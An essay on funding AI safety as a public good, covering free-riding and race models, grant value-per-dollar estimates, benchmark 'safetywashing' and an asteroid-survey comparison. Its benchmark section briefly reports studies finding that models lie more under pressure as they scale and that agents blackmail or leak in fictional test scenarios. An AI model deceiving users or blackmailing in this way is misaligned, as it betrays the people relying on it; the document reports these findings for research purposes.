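# Public goods for AI safety: choosing what to fund and getting it built

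## What makes safety work a public good

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence. It includes research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend (alignment research), methods for testing models before release, protection of models against theft, and plans for how companies and governments respond when something goes wrong. Much of this work is like a flood barrier that, once built, protects even people who didn't pay for it. Economists call these public goods and expect markets and voluntary effort to supply too little of them.

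The likely funders are frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), governments and philanthropic donors. Each benefits when another pays, so each has a reason to wait. The strength of that reason varies widely across safety work. Some work sells well, some needs only one willing funder, and some fails if a single company drops out, however much the others spend.

### Four kinds of goods

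Economists sort goods by two tests. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if the supplier can practically shut out people who do not pay. Together, the tests define four categories. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives an international example of each: a cross-border oil reserve (private), satellite networks (club), ocean fish stocks (common) and a stable climate (public). AI safety work can fall into any of the four.

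| | Supplier can shut out non-payers | Supplier cannot shut out non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private good: the filter a company runs on its own product | Common good: the hours of volunteers who maintain a free testing tool |
| One person's use leaves as much for others | Club good: a members-only database of AI incidents | Public good: a published method for testing models |

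The filter counts as a private good because it runs on one company's machines for that company's customers, and every request it checks takes computing time that nobody else can use. But a second company could copy the filter's code without taking anything from the first. The code's category depends partly on the owner, who could make it a public good by publishing it or a club good by selling licences.

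Excluding people who don't pay is an obvious way to raise money, but it is wasteful. A university that cannot afford the incident database would have used it without leaving less for the members. Few goods fit neatly into one category, however. James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the orthodox definition of a public good "highly restrictive" because it requires that an extra user add no cost. A published testing method comes close to meeting that definition, though somebody still has to answer the new user's questions.

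Blomquist and colleagues also separate the outcome of safety work from the means. A lower risk of disaster benefits everyone, but it is produced with resources that are rival and excludable, such as computing power, money and specialists' time. A company can therefore buy a private good, use it on its own model, and produce a public good that benefits others.

### A tool worth 20 that nobody builds

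Suppose five developers could all use the same testing tool, which costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each of them. The tool is worth 20 to them in total, but none of them would build it alone, since that would mean paying 10 for a benefit of 4. If they split the cost evenly, each would pay 2 and end up 2 better off. But a developer that lets the other four pay gets the full 4 for nothing, and if all five reason this way, nobody builds the tool.

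In a 1954 paper, Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should want. Supply should grow until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. A buyer of bread compares the price of a loaf with her own benefit from it, but everybody uses the same unit of a public good, so the benefits add up. *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2009) reviews the paper's long influence.

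Suppose, for example, that the tool comes in modules that cost 10 each, and that successive modules are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to each of the five developers. Together, the developers value the modules at 20, 15, 10 and 5. They should build three, because the third module's combined benefit just equals its cost. In *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, Bergstrom (1993) says the rule holds in this form provided that taxes do not distort what people do. Raising 10 through a tax on work or investment usually costs the economy more than 10, so a publicly funded tool often has to provide somewhat more benefit to be worth building.

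If one developer is bigger, so that the first module is worth 12 to it, that developer builds the module alone and comes out 2 ahead, while the other four benefit for free. Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to great powers, which might enforce AI safety standards because the standards suit them, and so benefit everyone else. They add that great powers acting without coordination may also contribute to a race.

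A privileged group gets something built, though usually too little. If the big developer's benefit from each additional module shrinks at the same rate as the others', a second module is worth 9 to it, less than the cost of 10, so it stops after one. The group as a whole would value the second module at 21 and the third at 14, so three should be built.

### Free-riding, coordination failure and racing

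Writers on AI policy often call every such shortfall a "coordination" problem. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, defines coordination failures as games in which defecting pays better whatever the others do, but counts bank runs among them. Bank runs don't fit that definition, because a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in does best to leave hers in too. Confusing the two kinds of problem costs funders money, because each kind needs a different solution.

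Free-riding means not paying for a good because one can enjoy it when others pay. A coordination failure is an outcome that everyone would leave for a better one if each could be sure the others would too. In a race, a developer that is cautious loses market share. The table shows invented payoffs for one of two developers in each situation.

| Situation | Both act | Only this developer acts | Only the rival acts | Neither acts |
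|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding: each can build a module that costs 5 and is worth 4 to each of them | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Coordination failure: each can adopt a common format for incident reports | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Race: each can delay a release to run safety tests | 3 | −4 | 5 | −1 |

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a rule for reading such a table. If p is the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival acts, the developer should act when p times the first column plus (1 − p) times the second exceeds p times the third plus (1 − p) times the fourth. In the free-riding row, acting is worth 4p − 1 and holding back is worth 4p, so holding back is better by 1 however much the developer trusts its rival. With the report format, acting is worth 4p − 1 and holding back is worth nothing, so a developer adopts the format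 if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to do the same. In the race, caution is worth 7p − 4 and haste is worth 6p − 1, so haste is better at every p.

Free-riding and racing are thus both prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by holding back although both would prefer that both act, but they call for different remedies. An outside donor can end the free-riding by paying for the modules, without the players having to trust each other. A donor can do far less good in the race, because a cautious player loses time, which its rival uses to take customers. For the report format, the players need hardly any money, only a credible sign that the other side will switch.

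Changing the payoffs would help in the race. Suppose a regulator fines any developer that skips the tests. A fine of 2.5 cuts the payoff for haste from 5 to 2.5 when the rival is careful, and from −1 to −3.5 when it is not. Caution is then the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful, so the race has become a coordination problem. A fine above 3 makes caution the better choice in every case. Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation: trust that others will reciprocate, a large shared gain from cooperating, small losses for a company that is careful when others are not, small gains for one that defects when others cooperate, and a bad outcome for everybody if all defect. Fines, liability and customers' distaste for unsafe products affect the last four. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies do not race to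 the bottom on safety, even though speed is worth a lot to them.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more.

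With µ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, e, lowers these figures to zero and 60%. Information about capabilities raises the risk. With two teams at the lower enmity, it rises from zero to about 42% when each team can see the other's capability, because a leader with a close pursuer cuts its precautions. These figures come from a stylised model in which skimping on safety always makes a team faster and a single winner ends the contest, so they should not be read as forecasts. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may have no finish line and that the first company to market often has less of an advantage than people assume. When that advantage is small, companies are under less pressure to cut corners.

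### Whose effort sets the level

The five developers' testing tool needed only one builder, but plenty of safety work needs effort from more than one party. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort determines the supply. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduced his scheme in an essay that applied it to AI. The table adds an AI safety example to each of his types.

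| Type of supply | The level depends on | Barrett's example | Example in AI safety | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | The single most successful effort | Asteroid defence | A breakthrough in alignment research | Deciding who pays |
| Weakest link | The least careful participant | Disease eradication | Protection of dangerous models against theft | Holding everyone to a minimum |
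| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change | Repairing flaws in widely used software | Raising money and enforcing shares |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone refraining from something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Keeping models above an agreed danger level off the market | Enforcement |
| Common standard | Everyone doing the same thing | Measurement of time | One format for incident reports | Reaching enough adopters |

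In Barrett's scheme, mutual restraint and common standards need no cost-sharing. A best-shot good may need a lot of money but usually needs little enforcement. Grants therefore suit best-shot work, and a donor who wants restraint has to fund something else, such as ways to check that others keep their commitments.

A project can also change from one type of public good to another. Discovering a method that makes models safe is a best-shot good, but getting every developer to apply it is a weakest-link good, because if four of five companies apply it, the fifth company's model is still dangerous. Funding the discovery therefore doesn't ensure the adoption that safety also requires.

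An AI Impacts essay divides the task differently. It treats the technical problem of controlling a system far more capable than people as a best-shot good that some government would probably make a serious effort to supply if there were no race. Keeping any one country from seizing the benefits for itself requires mutual restraint, which the essay considers much harder. It cites the taboo against using nuclear weapons as a possible precedent. That taboo grew partly from a shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean. The essay assumes that governments lead AI development, but companies lead it now. A company has less reason than a government to pay for the safety of a whole population, so the essay's optimism about technical work only partly applies.

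Blomquist and colleagues use three of Barrett's types and place shared standards for safety assessment under aggregate effort, by analogy with the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals. Barrett has a separate category for standards, and the right category depends on how much work compliance takes. A common file format takes little work, and companies keep using it once others do. A standard that requires months of testing gives each company a reason to cheat or move abroad, which makes it more like the ozone phase-out.

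The Oxford Martin paper gives four reasons for caution about calling safety a public good. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that build frontier models may feel less responsible for it. Companies that expect to have to share their safety advances may invest less in them. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their development, as many did with limits on emissions. Some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives rival states a reason not to share it.

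### What customers and insurers already pay for

A company whose model gives wrong answers or leaks customers' data loses business. One objection to outside funding is therefore that safety is partly a private good, and the money would only replace what companies would have spent anyway. A long literature on product safety supports this objection. As Askell and colleagues summarise it, buyers who know about a defect pay less or go elsewhere, injured customers sue, and a bad reputation lasts. Insurers add to the pressure when they price policies by risk.

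But that discipline covers only the risks customers can recognize and the losses the company itself bears. Buyers of a complex model can seldom judge how safe it is. Many of the people AI could harm never bought anything, such as defendants who get a wrong score from a court's risk-scoring software, or people not yet born. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents involving a product's own buyers, where market forces reinforce liability law, from catastrophes that harm outsiders, where they do so much less. Trout has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but the reasoning does not depend on that interest.

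Part of that reasoning is that a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, a problem lawyers call judgment-proofness. A company with 1 billion dollars in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 500 billion dollars of harm creates an expected harm of 500 million dollars. But its expected payment is only 1 million dollars, because courts can take no more than its assets. If profit is its only motive, the company will spend at most 1 million dollars on a precaution worth 500 million to everyone else.

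The other weak spot is safety research, which has large costs up front and produces results that spread to competitors. Trout therefore expects developers to do too little of it, even where they would all gain. Preparation for emergencies has a similar problem, because a company that keeps staff and plans on standby pays for them while everyone benefits. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that developers' published safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and largely neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha also points to experiments on climate cooperation in which contributions collapsed when the players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. The parallel with AI is plausible, since nobody knows where the threshold for an AI catastrophe lies either,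 but players in a laboratory game have less at stake than companies do and fewer ways to talk to each other.

So the objection holds for much of what companies call safety, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers, which doesn't need a donor. Donors probably do need to fund published methods for measuring whether a model could help someone make a weapon, research whose results any competitor can copy, joint plans for emergencies, and the upkeep of shared tools that nobody owns.

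### How much a society should spend

Samuelson's condition can also be applied, at least roughly, to total spending. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about 10 million dollars per life that American agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much of this a society should spend depends on how far spending lowers the risk.

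In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction, with the risk occurring once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

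Because nobody knows these quantities, Jones ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2% and wide ranges for the rest. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, or more than 310 billion dollars a year for the United States, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. The best amount was zero in 33.1% of the runs, those where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline, making the spending five times less effective is enough to reduce the best amount to zero.

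The value of a life is the best established of these inputs. The effectiveness of spending is the least certain, because Jones has no data on it. He tries everything from no effect to the removal of 99% of the removable risk for one year's GDP. The 8.1% therefore comes from spreading probability evenly over a range of guesses, and a reader who thinks that money currently buys little safety should put the figure much lower. Across most of the range, though, large spending is justified without a high probability of doom or any concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

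Jones calibrates the model on American lives and incomes. If his baseline is roughly right, the United States would gain from paying even if no other country contributed, which would make the world a privileged group in Olson's sense. A single American would not gain in the same way, because her own contribution would not change the risk. A single developer is in a similar position. Jones told Gilson that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, with each reasoning that the race will go on without it, and he suggested a tax on the chips that AI runs on to pay for safety research.

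## How to judge whether a public good is worth funding

Jones's estimate is a total for a whole country, but a donor with 2 million dollars has to choose among individual proposals. A proposal can describe a public good and still not be worth funding. Somebody else may already be building it, the people who need it may never install it, or it may be ready only after the harm has happened. Asking the seven questions in the table will reveal most of these problems, and the middle column shows where each question fits into a simple estimate of what a grant achieves.

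| Question | Place in the estimate | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm would the good prevent? | B, the benefit if every intended user adopts it | Nobody can describe an accident it would stop |
| Who would build it anyway? | p0, the chance that it exists and works without the grant | A company already has a team on it |
| Which step is the bottleneck? | p1, the chance with the grant, or a | The grant pays for a step that was going well |
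| Who must adopt it, and why would they? | a, the share of intended users who adopt it | Users bear a cost and gain nothing |
| Who pays for upkeep? | C, the cost including upkeep | The money runs out on release day |
| Does publishing it make AI more powerful or help attackers? | A deduction from the benefit | Attackers can use it sooner than defenders |
| Does it arrive in time? | The date for which the funder judges p0 and p1 | The danger comes first |

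The bottleneck is the step that limits the whole result, so money spent on other steps achieves little. For example, AI systems that find flaws in open-source software protect nobody until someone fixes the flaws.

### What a dollar buys

The estimate multiplies what the grant adds to the chance of success by adoption and benefit, then divides by cost:

value per dollar = (p1 − p0) × a × B / C

Suppose three hypothetical tools would each prevent $100 million of harm if all their intended users adopted them. The first is a test suite that checks models before release. The second is an alarm that warns a developer that someone is copying its model. The third is an audit log that records what AI agents do, but hardly any company wants to install it.

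| Tool | p0 | p1 | a | C (millions) | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1: test suite | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2 | 9 |
| Tool 2: theft alarm | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 5 | 4 |
| Tool 3: audit log | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Tool 1, if a rival project is nearly finished | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.5 |

The test suite looks best, at 9 dollars of prevented harm per dollar. Then the funder hears that a large developer has almost finished its own free suite, which raises p0 to 0.75. The grant now adds only 0.05 to the chance of success, and the suite drops from first place to last, although the tool itself has not changed. A funder who ignored p0 would estimate 24 dollars of prevented harm per dollar in both cases.

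A funder rarely needs to know p0 to two decimal places to rank the tools. The test suite ranks first as long as p0 is below 0.65, so the funder only has to find out whether it is, and a few phone calls to developers and other donors may be enough. The other inputs also need to be only accurate enough to settle the ranking. If the funder has overestimated adoption of the test suite by a factor of two, its value falls from 9 to 4.5, about the same as the audit log's 4. A gap between 9 and 4 is therefore not large when every input is a guess.

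The audit log is almost certain to work, but low adoption limits its value. Raising p1 from 0.9 to 1 would prevent only another $500,000 of harm. If a second million dollars, spent on persuading companies and simplifying installation, raised adoption from 5% to 30%, the whole project would prevent $27 million of harm for $2 million. That is $13.50 of harm prevented per dollar, more than for any tool in the table.

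Adoption can also depend on who builds the good. If the rival developer planned to sell licences to its test suite, perhaps only 20% of the intended users would have it. The funder should then subtract p0 times adoption without the grant (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10) from p1 times adoption with it (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48). The difference, 0.38, makes the grant worth 19 per dollar. Turning a club good into a public good can be worth paying for even when someone would have built the club good anyway.

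Both probabilities depend on the deadline. If the danger arrives in one year, a tool's p0 is near zero even if some company will certainly build it in three, and its p1 is near zero if the grant would take two years to deliver it. The cost should also include upkeep. A suite that takes 1 million dollars to build and 200,000 a year to maintain for five years costs 2 million, so a funder who counted only the building would overestimate its value per dollar by a factor of two.

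Publishing a tool can also cause harm, whether or not defenders adopt it. If H is that harm, the benefit in the formula becomes a × B − H. At 60% adoption, the test suite prevents 60 million dollars of harm, so an H of 40 million cuts its value from 9 per dollar to 3. Publishing is riskiest for goods that few defenders will use, because a smaller H can cancel their benefit. The audit log prevents only 5 million dollars of harm at its low adoption, so an H of 5 million would reduce its value to zero.

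### Paying for a second team

The cheapest way to get a public good is often not the most reliable. Suppose a tool would detect sabotage in code written by AI, B is again 100 million dollars, adoption is 50%, and nobody would build the tool without a grant. Funding one team would cost 2 million dollars and have a 0.6 chance of success, for an expected benefit of 15 dollars per dollar spent. Adding a second, independent team with the same cost and chance of success would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, but it would double the cost and reduce the expected benefit to 10.5 dollars per dollar spent.

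A second team is worth funding when its added chance of success is worth more than the next project on the funder's list, so the average for the pair is the wrong figure to use. The second team adds 0.24 to the chance of success, which brings 6 per dollar. That is well below the first team's 15, but more than a grant for the theft alarm or the audit log would bring.

Funding a second team from the start also has to be worth more than waiting. If there is time to see how the first team does, the funder can hire the second only if the first fails. That gives the same 0.84 chance of success at an expected cost of 2.8 million instead of 4 million. Running both at once makes sense when the deadline is too close to try one after the other.

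This assumes that the teams fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose both use the same method, and there is a 30% chance the method cannot work. If each team still has a 0.6 chance overall, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.69, and the second team adds less than 0.09. Its value falls to about 2 per dollar. In general, the chance that at least one of two such teams succeeds is 0.84 − 0.24r, where r is the correlation between their outcomes (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always succeed or fail together).

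A weaker team with a different method can therefore be the better one to fund. If it has only a 0.4 chance of success but fails independently of the first team, it adds 0.16 to the chance that at least one team succeeds. That is nearly twice what the stronger team that shares the first team's method would add. Funding a second team in this way helps with best-shot goods but does little for weakest-link ones.

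### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Funders often have to choose a field before they have proposals to compare. Many effective altruists, who try to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, rate fields on importance, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation that published *Improving incentives and governance for global public goods*, applies the same three tests when it looks for problems that are large in scale, neglected and solvable.

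In its exact form, the framework is a product of three ratios:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in spending) × (% increase in spending / extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Suppose solving a problem completely is worth $1 billion, the field spends $10 million a year, and each 1% increase in spending solves another 0.1% of the problem. An extra $1 million increases spending by 10%, which solves 1% of the problem and does $10 million of good, or $10 per extra dollar. If the field already spent $100 million a year, the same $1 million would do only $1 million of good.

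The three tests can give conflicting results. 80,000 Hours thinks better global governance would have a high impact and that fewer people work on it than one might expect, but that it looks extremely difficult to achieve. The organization recommends work on global public goods only sometimes, because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top-priority areas.

Critics mostly object to the use of neglectedness as a criterion. In the example, the neglected field ranks higher because tractability is the same in both fields, which amounts to assuming diminishing returns. Many public goods don't have diminishing returns. Suppose a tool takes $12 million to finish and is useless until then. A donor who avoids the project because others have already given $11 million is making a mistake, since the last million is what makes the tool usable.

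Neglect can also be a bad sign. Other funders may have looked at the problem and found no way to make progress, in which case low spending is evidence of low tractability. A funder who scores neglectedness and tractability separately will miss this. Funders also learn little about a proposal from a rating of its whole field, since a crowded field may contain a step that nobody has funded, and poor projects may be proposed in a neglected one.

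People who already have good estimates of p0, p1, a, B and C don't need the framework, because they can calculate the grant's value directly. The framework is more useful earlier, for deciding where to look for proposals. It works badly when a committee scores each factor out of ten and adds up the scores, because a problem that nobody can make progress on should get close to zero overall, however important and neglected it is.

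### When safety scores track capability

Safety work sometimes makes AI systems more powerful, which is called capability spillover. For example, training a chatbot to give answers people prefer tends to make it more useful, because people prefer competent assistants. Spillover gives companies a reason to adopt the work, but also a reason to pay for it themselves, which raises p0.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied the related question of whether benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, can measure safety separately from general ability. They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation. They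 then correlated the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
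| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its scores on those by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and they suspect that researchers do something similar in grant applications by describing ordinary capability work as safety work.

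They advise leaving properties that improve with scale to the companies and funding work on the ones that don't. A high correlation is mainly evidence of a high p0, because better models will probably bring the improvement without a grant. It is weaker evidence of spillover, because capable models can score well even if a method that raises the score doesn't raise capability. To test for spillover, a funder could ask the applicant to measure one model's capabilities before and after applying the method.

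Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep to such rules once a benchmark becomes popular, and prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. The choice of measure also matters a lot, as with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards being right. Another measure, which isolates calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

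*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether a model lies under pressure separately from whether it knows the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a correlation of 87.3%) while honesty fell (−59.9%). So work on honesty looks like a better use of a donor's money than work on factual accuracy, even though both can be called truthfulness.

These correlations can change. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the *Safetywashing* results on the Alignment Forum, notes that TruthfulQA tracked scale less closely among weaker models and suggests that sycophancy might also come to track scale more closely as models improve. The 2024 models are also far behind today's, so a funder should use newer data where they exist.

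Newer data partly support the original finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability benchmarks than to one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was negative. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or refuse harmless ones too often, did measure something separate. The bias result seems to conflict with the low correlations in *Safetywashing*, but the correlations depend heavily on which score is used. A model can fail the popular BBQ bias test by reasoning badly, and Desai and colleagues found that the test's accuracy score, the one developers usually report, tracks reasoning more closely than other bias tests.

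Safety scores track general capability less consistently for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 60% with success on ordinary tasks, at 8% with resistance to jailbreaks and at −44% with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The last correlation weakened to −16% when the sample grew to 40 models. Two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −64% among seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared among 18. A correlation from a handful of models is therefore weak grounds for a grant decision.

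Wang and colleagues also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of 21 models on the headline score of R-Judge, a benchmark for spotting dangerous behaviour by agents. Even a benchmark that is independent of capability may be a poor guide to B. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers had defined in advance and 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how bad each failure is. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. To estimate B, a funder has to ask how often the failure occurs in real use and how much harm it causes.

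### Lists of missing goods

Some organisations publish lists of public goods that nobody is building, which saves funders part of the search. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy nonprofit, asked researchers and engineers to describe what America needs for advanced AI but nobody will build fast enough by default. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) collected 16 of their proposals, nine on speeding up science and seven on security. The security proposals include protecting AI models against theft by foreign states and detecting new pathogens from genetic material.

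In January 2026, IFP opened the list to anyone with a pitch of 200 to 400 words. A pitch must explain why the problem matters, in lives or dollars for example, and why markets will not solve it in time, and it must propose a concrete solution. IFP accepts only projects that address a market failure or a gap in policy. Its staff and outside experts then help the author write a full plan over 8 to 14 weeks, and IFP introduces the author to possible funders. The pitch instructions cover B and p0 but not adoption or upkeep, so a funder should ask about those when the full plan arrives.

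By IFP's own account, four of the original 16 had led to new money or legislation by January 2026:

- A plan to adapt science funding to large AI projects inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation and a bill with support from both parties.
- A philanthropic fund based on another proposal will buy companies' technical documents from drug approval applications, which could serve as training data for AI.
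- The author of The Great Refactor, a plan to remove a common class of flaws from open-source code, won grants to explore founding a nonprofit.
- A plan for automated checks of scientific results became the basis of a bill, which was still a draft and had not reached Congress.

Only The Great Refactor comes from the security half of the list. IFP also mentions authors who are continuing their own work at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, but many of them might have done so without the list. The same doubt applies to the larger successes, since IFP has an interest in them and a proposal can inspire a programme that officials already wanted. A published plan may also attract other donors, which raises p0.

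Convergent Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, covers science more broadly. Its *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, built with scientists' help, links gaps in research to the tools or data that could fill them. The entries are mid-sized pieces of infrastructure, too large for a typical academic lab and too far from a product for a company. According to Schmidt Futures' *Creating Platforms for Scale*, research passes Convergent's test if it needs unusual scale and coordination and industry cannot quickly make money from it. Convergent finds candidates through long conversations with scientists about what holds their fields back, a method it explains in *Scientific Roadmapping*.

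Convergent Research reports that more than 30 donors and institutions have provided almost 400 million dollars since 2021. The money launched almost a dozen focused research organisations, teams that each build one such piece of infrastructure. The number of organisations does not show how many gaps on the map have a funder, but the map links each missing tool to groups already working on it, and a donor can start there when estimating p0.

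## Asteroid surveys

The search for asteroids that could hit Earth has had a published goal and a public record of progress for three decades, so it shows what happens after someone identifies a missing public good. In a 1992 report, scientists advising NASA, the American space agency, recommended a coordinated search, the Spaceguard Survey, to find 90% of Earth-crossing asteroids more than one kilometre across within 25 years. A 1995 report estimated that 15 years would be enough, and in 1998 NASA adopted the goal with a deadline of 2008. Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) recount this history in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* and explain that an asteroid less than one kilometre across could devastate a region but would probably not cause a worldwide catastrophe.

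NASA paid for several search programmes, which reached the goal by 2011, three years late. By then, astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981 such asteroids, according to *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013), a short review by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy.

The next goal has gone much worse. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) recommended finding 90% of potentially hazardous objects over 140 metres, which it expected to take 7 to 20 years and cost between $236 million and $397 million. In 2005, Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth objects of that size, but provided no specific funding, according to an expert report covered by SpaceNews. In 2013, Coefficient Giving put spending at about $20 million a year, while the National Research Council thought that even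 finishing in 2030 would take $50 million a year. NASA's asteroid budget then rose sharply, but in 2026 astronomers still knew of fewer than half of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*.

### Why this is the easy case

Asteroid defence is a best-shot good, so one country can supply it for everyone. A catalogue of asteroids also needs no adoption. Once astronomers have worked out an object's orbit, every government can use the result. Asteroid surveys also face no adversary trying to evade detection.

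It is less obvious that one country gains enough to pay for everyone. Stokes and colleagues estimate that the remaining risk averages about 180 casualties a year worldwide. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so their share is about seven. Even if every casualty is a death and each death is valued at $10 million, the United States should pay at most about $72 million a year to remove the whole risk. That is not much more than the $50 million a year the National Research Council asked for.

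Progress is also easy to measure, although nobody can see the undiscovered asteroids. Astronomers estimate how many remain partly from how often their surveys detect known objects. If nearly every detection is a repeat, few are left to find. The estimate can still change. NASA's 2003 study assumed about 1,100 asteroids over one kilometre, and Stokes and colleagues assumed 934. The 911 known in 2011 would have been only 83% of the 2003 total, so NASA met its goal partly because the estimated total had fallen.

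Searching for asteroids costs little compared with the expected loss from impacts. Stokes and colleagues valued the remaining risk at $757 million a year. They thought a search system costing $750 million to $2 billion in total could, over 9 to 25 years, identify the objects that account for 90% of the risk from asteroids too small to have global effects.

### What a telescope is worth

To reach such figures, Stokes and colleagues divided asteroids into size classes and added up the risk from each:

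remaining risk = sum over sizes of (share not yet found × expected impacts × damage per impact)

By one estimate, an asteroid over one kilometre across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one over 50 metres about once in 1,000 years. A telescope's benefit is the amount by which it lowers the expected damage, which includes deaths, injuries and lost property. The method therefore counts the risk from an asteroid as removed once the asteroid is in the catalogue, although somebody would still have to deflect it or evacuate the area if it were on course for Earth.

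The table gives their results for the first five years of operation, in millions of 2017 dollars. The costs follow from their benefit-to-cost ratios.

| System | Benefit | Benefit without global disasters | Approximate cost | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing telescopes only | 332 | 23 | – | – |
| New 2-metre telescope on the ground | 1,455 | 42 | 80 | 17.7 |
| New 50-centimetre infrared telescope in space | 2,522 | 220 | 760 | 3.3 |

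Existing telescopes would have delivered $332 million of benefit anyway. The value-per-dollar formula subtracts that amount, which lowers the space telescope's return from 3.3 to about 2.9. The ground telescope is far better value, and choosing the space telescope instead adds only about $1.60 of benefit per extra dollar over the five years. But Stokes and colleagues concluded that the 140-metre goal requires a telescope in space. Congress in effect chose the more expensive instrument by setting its goal as a size. Stokes and colleagues recommended stating future goals as an amount of risk instead.

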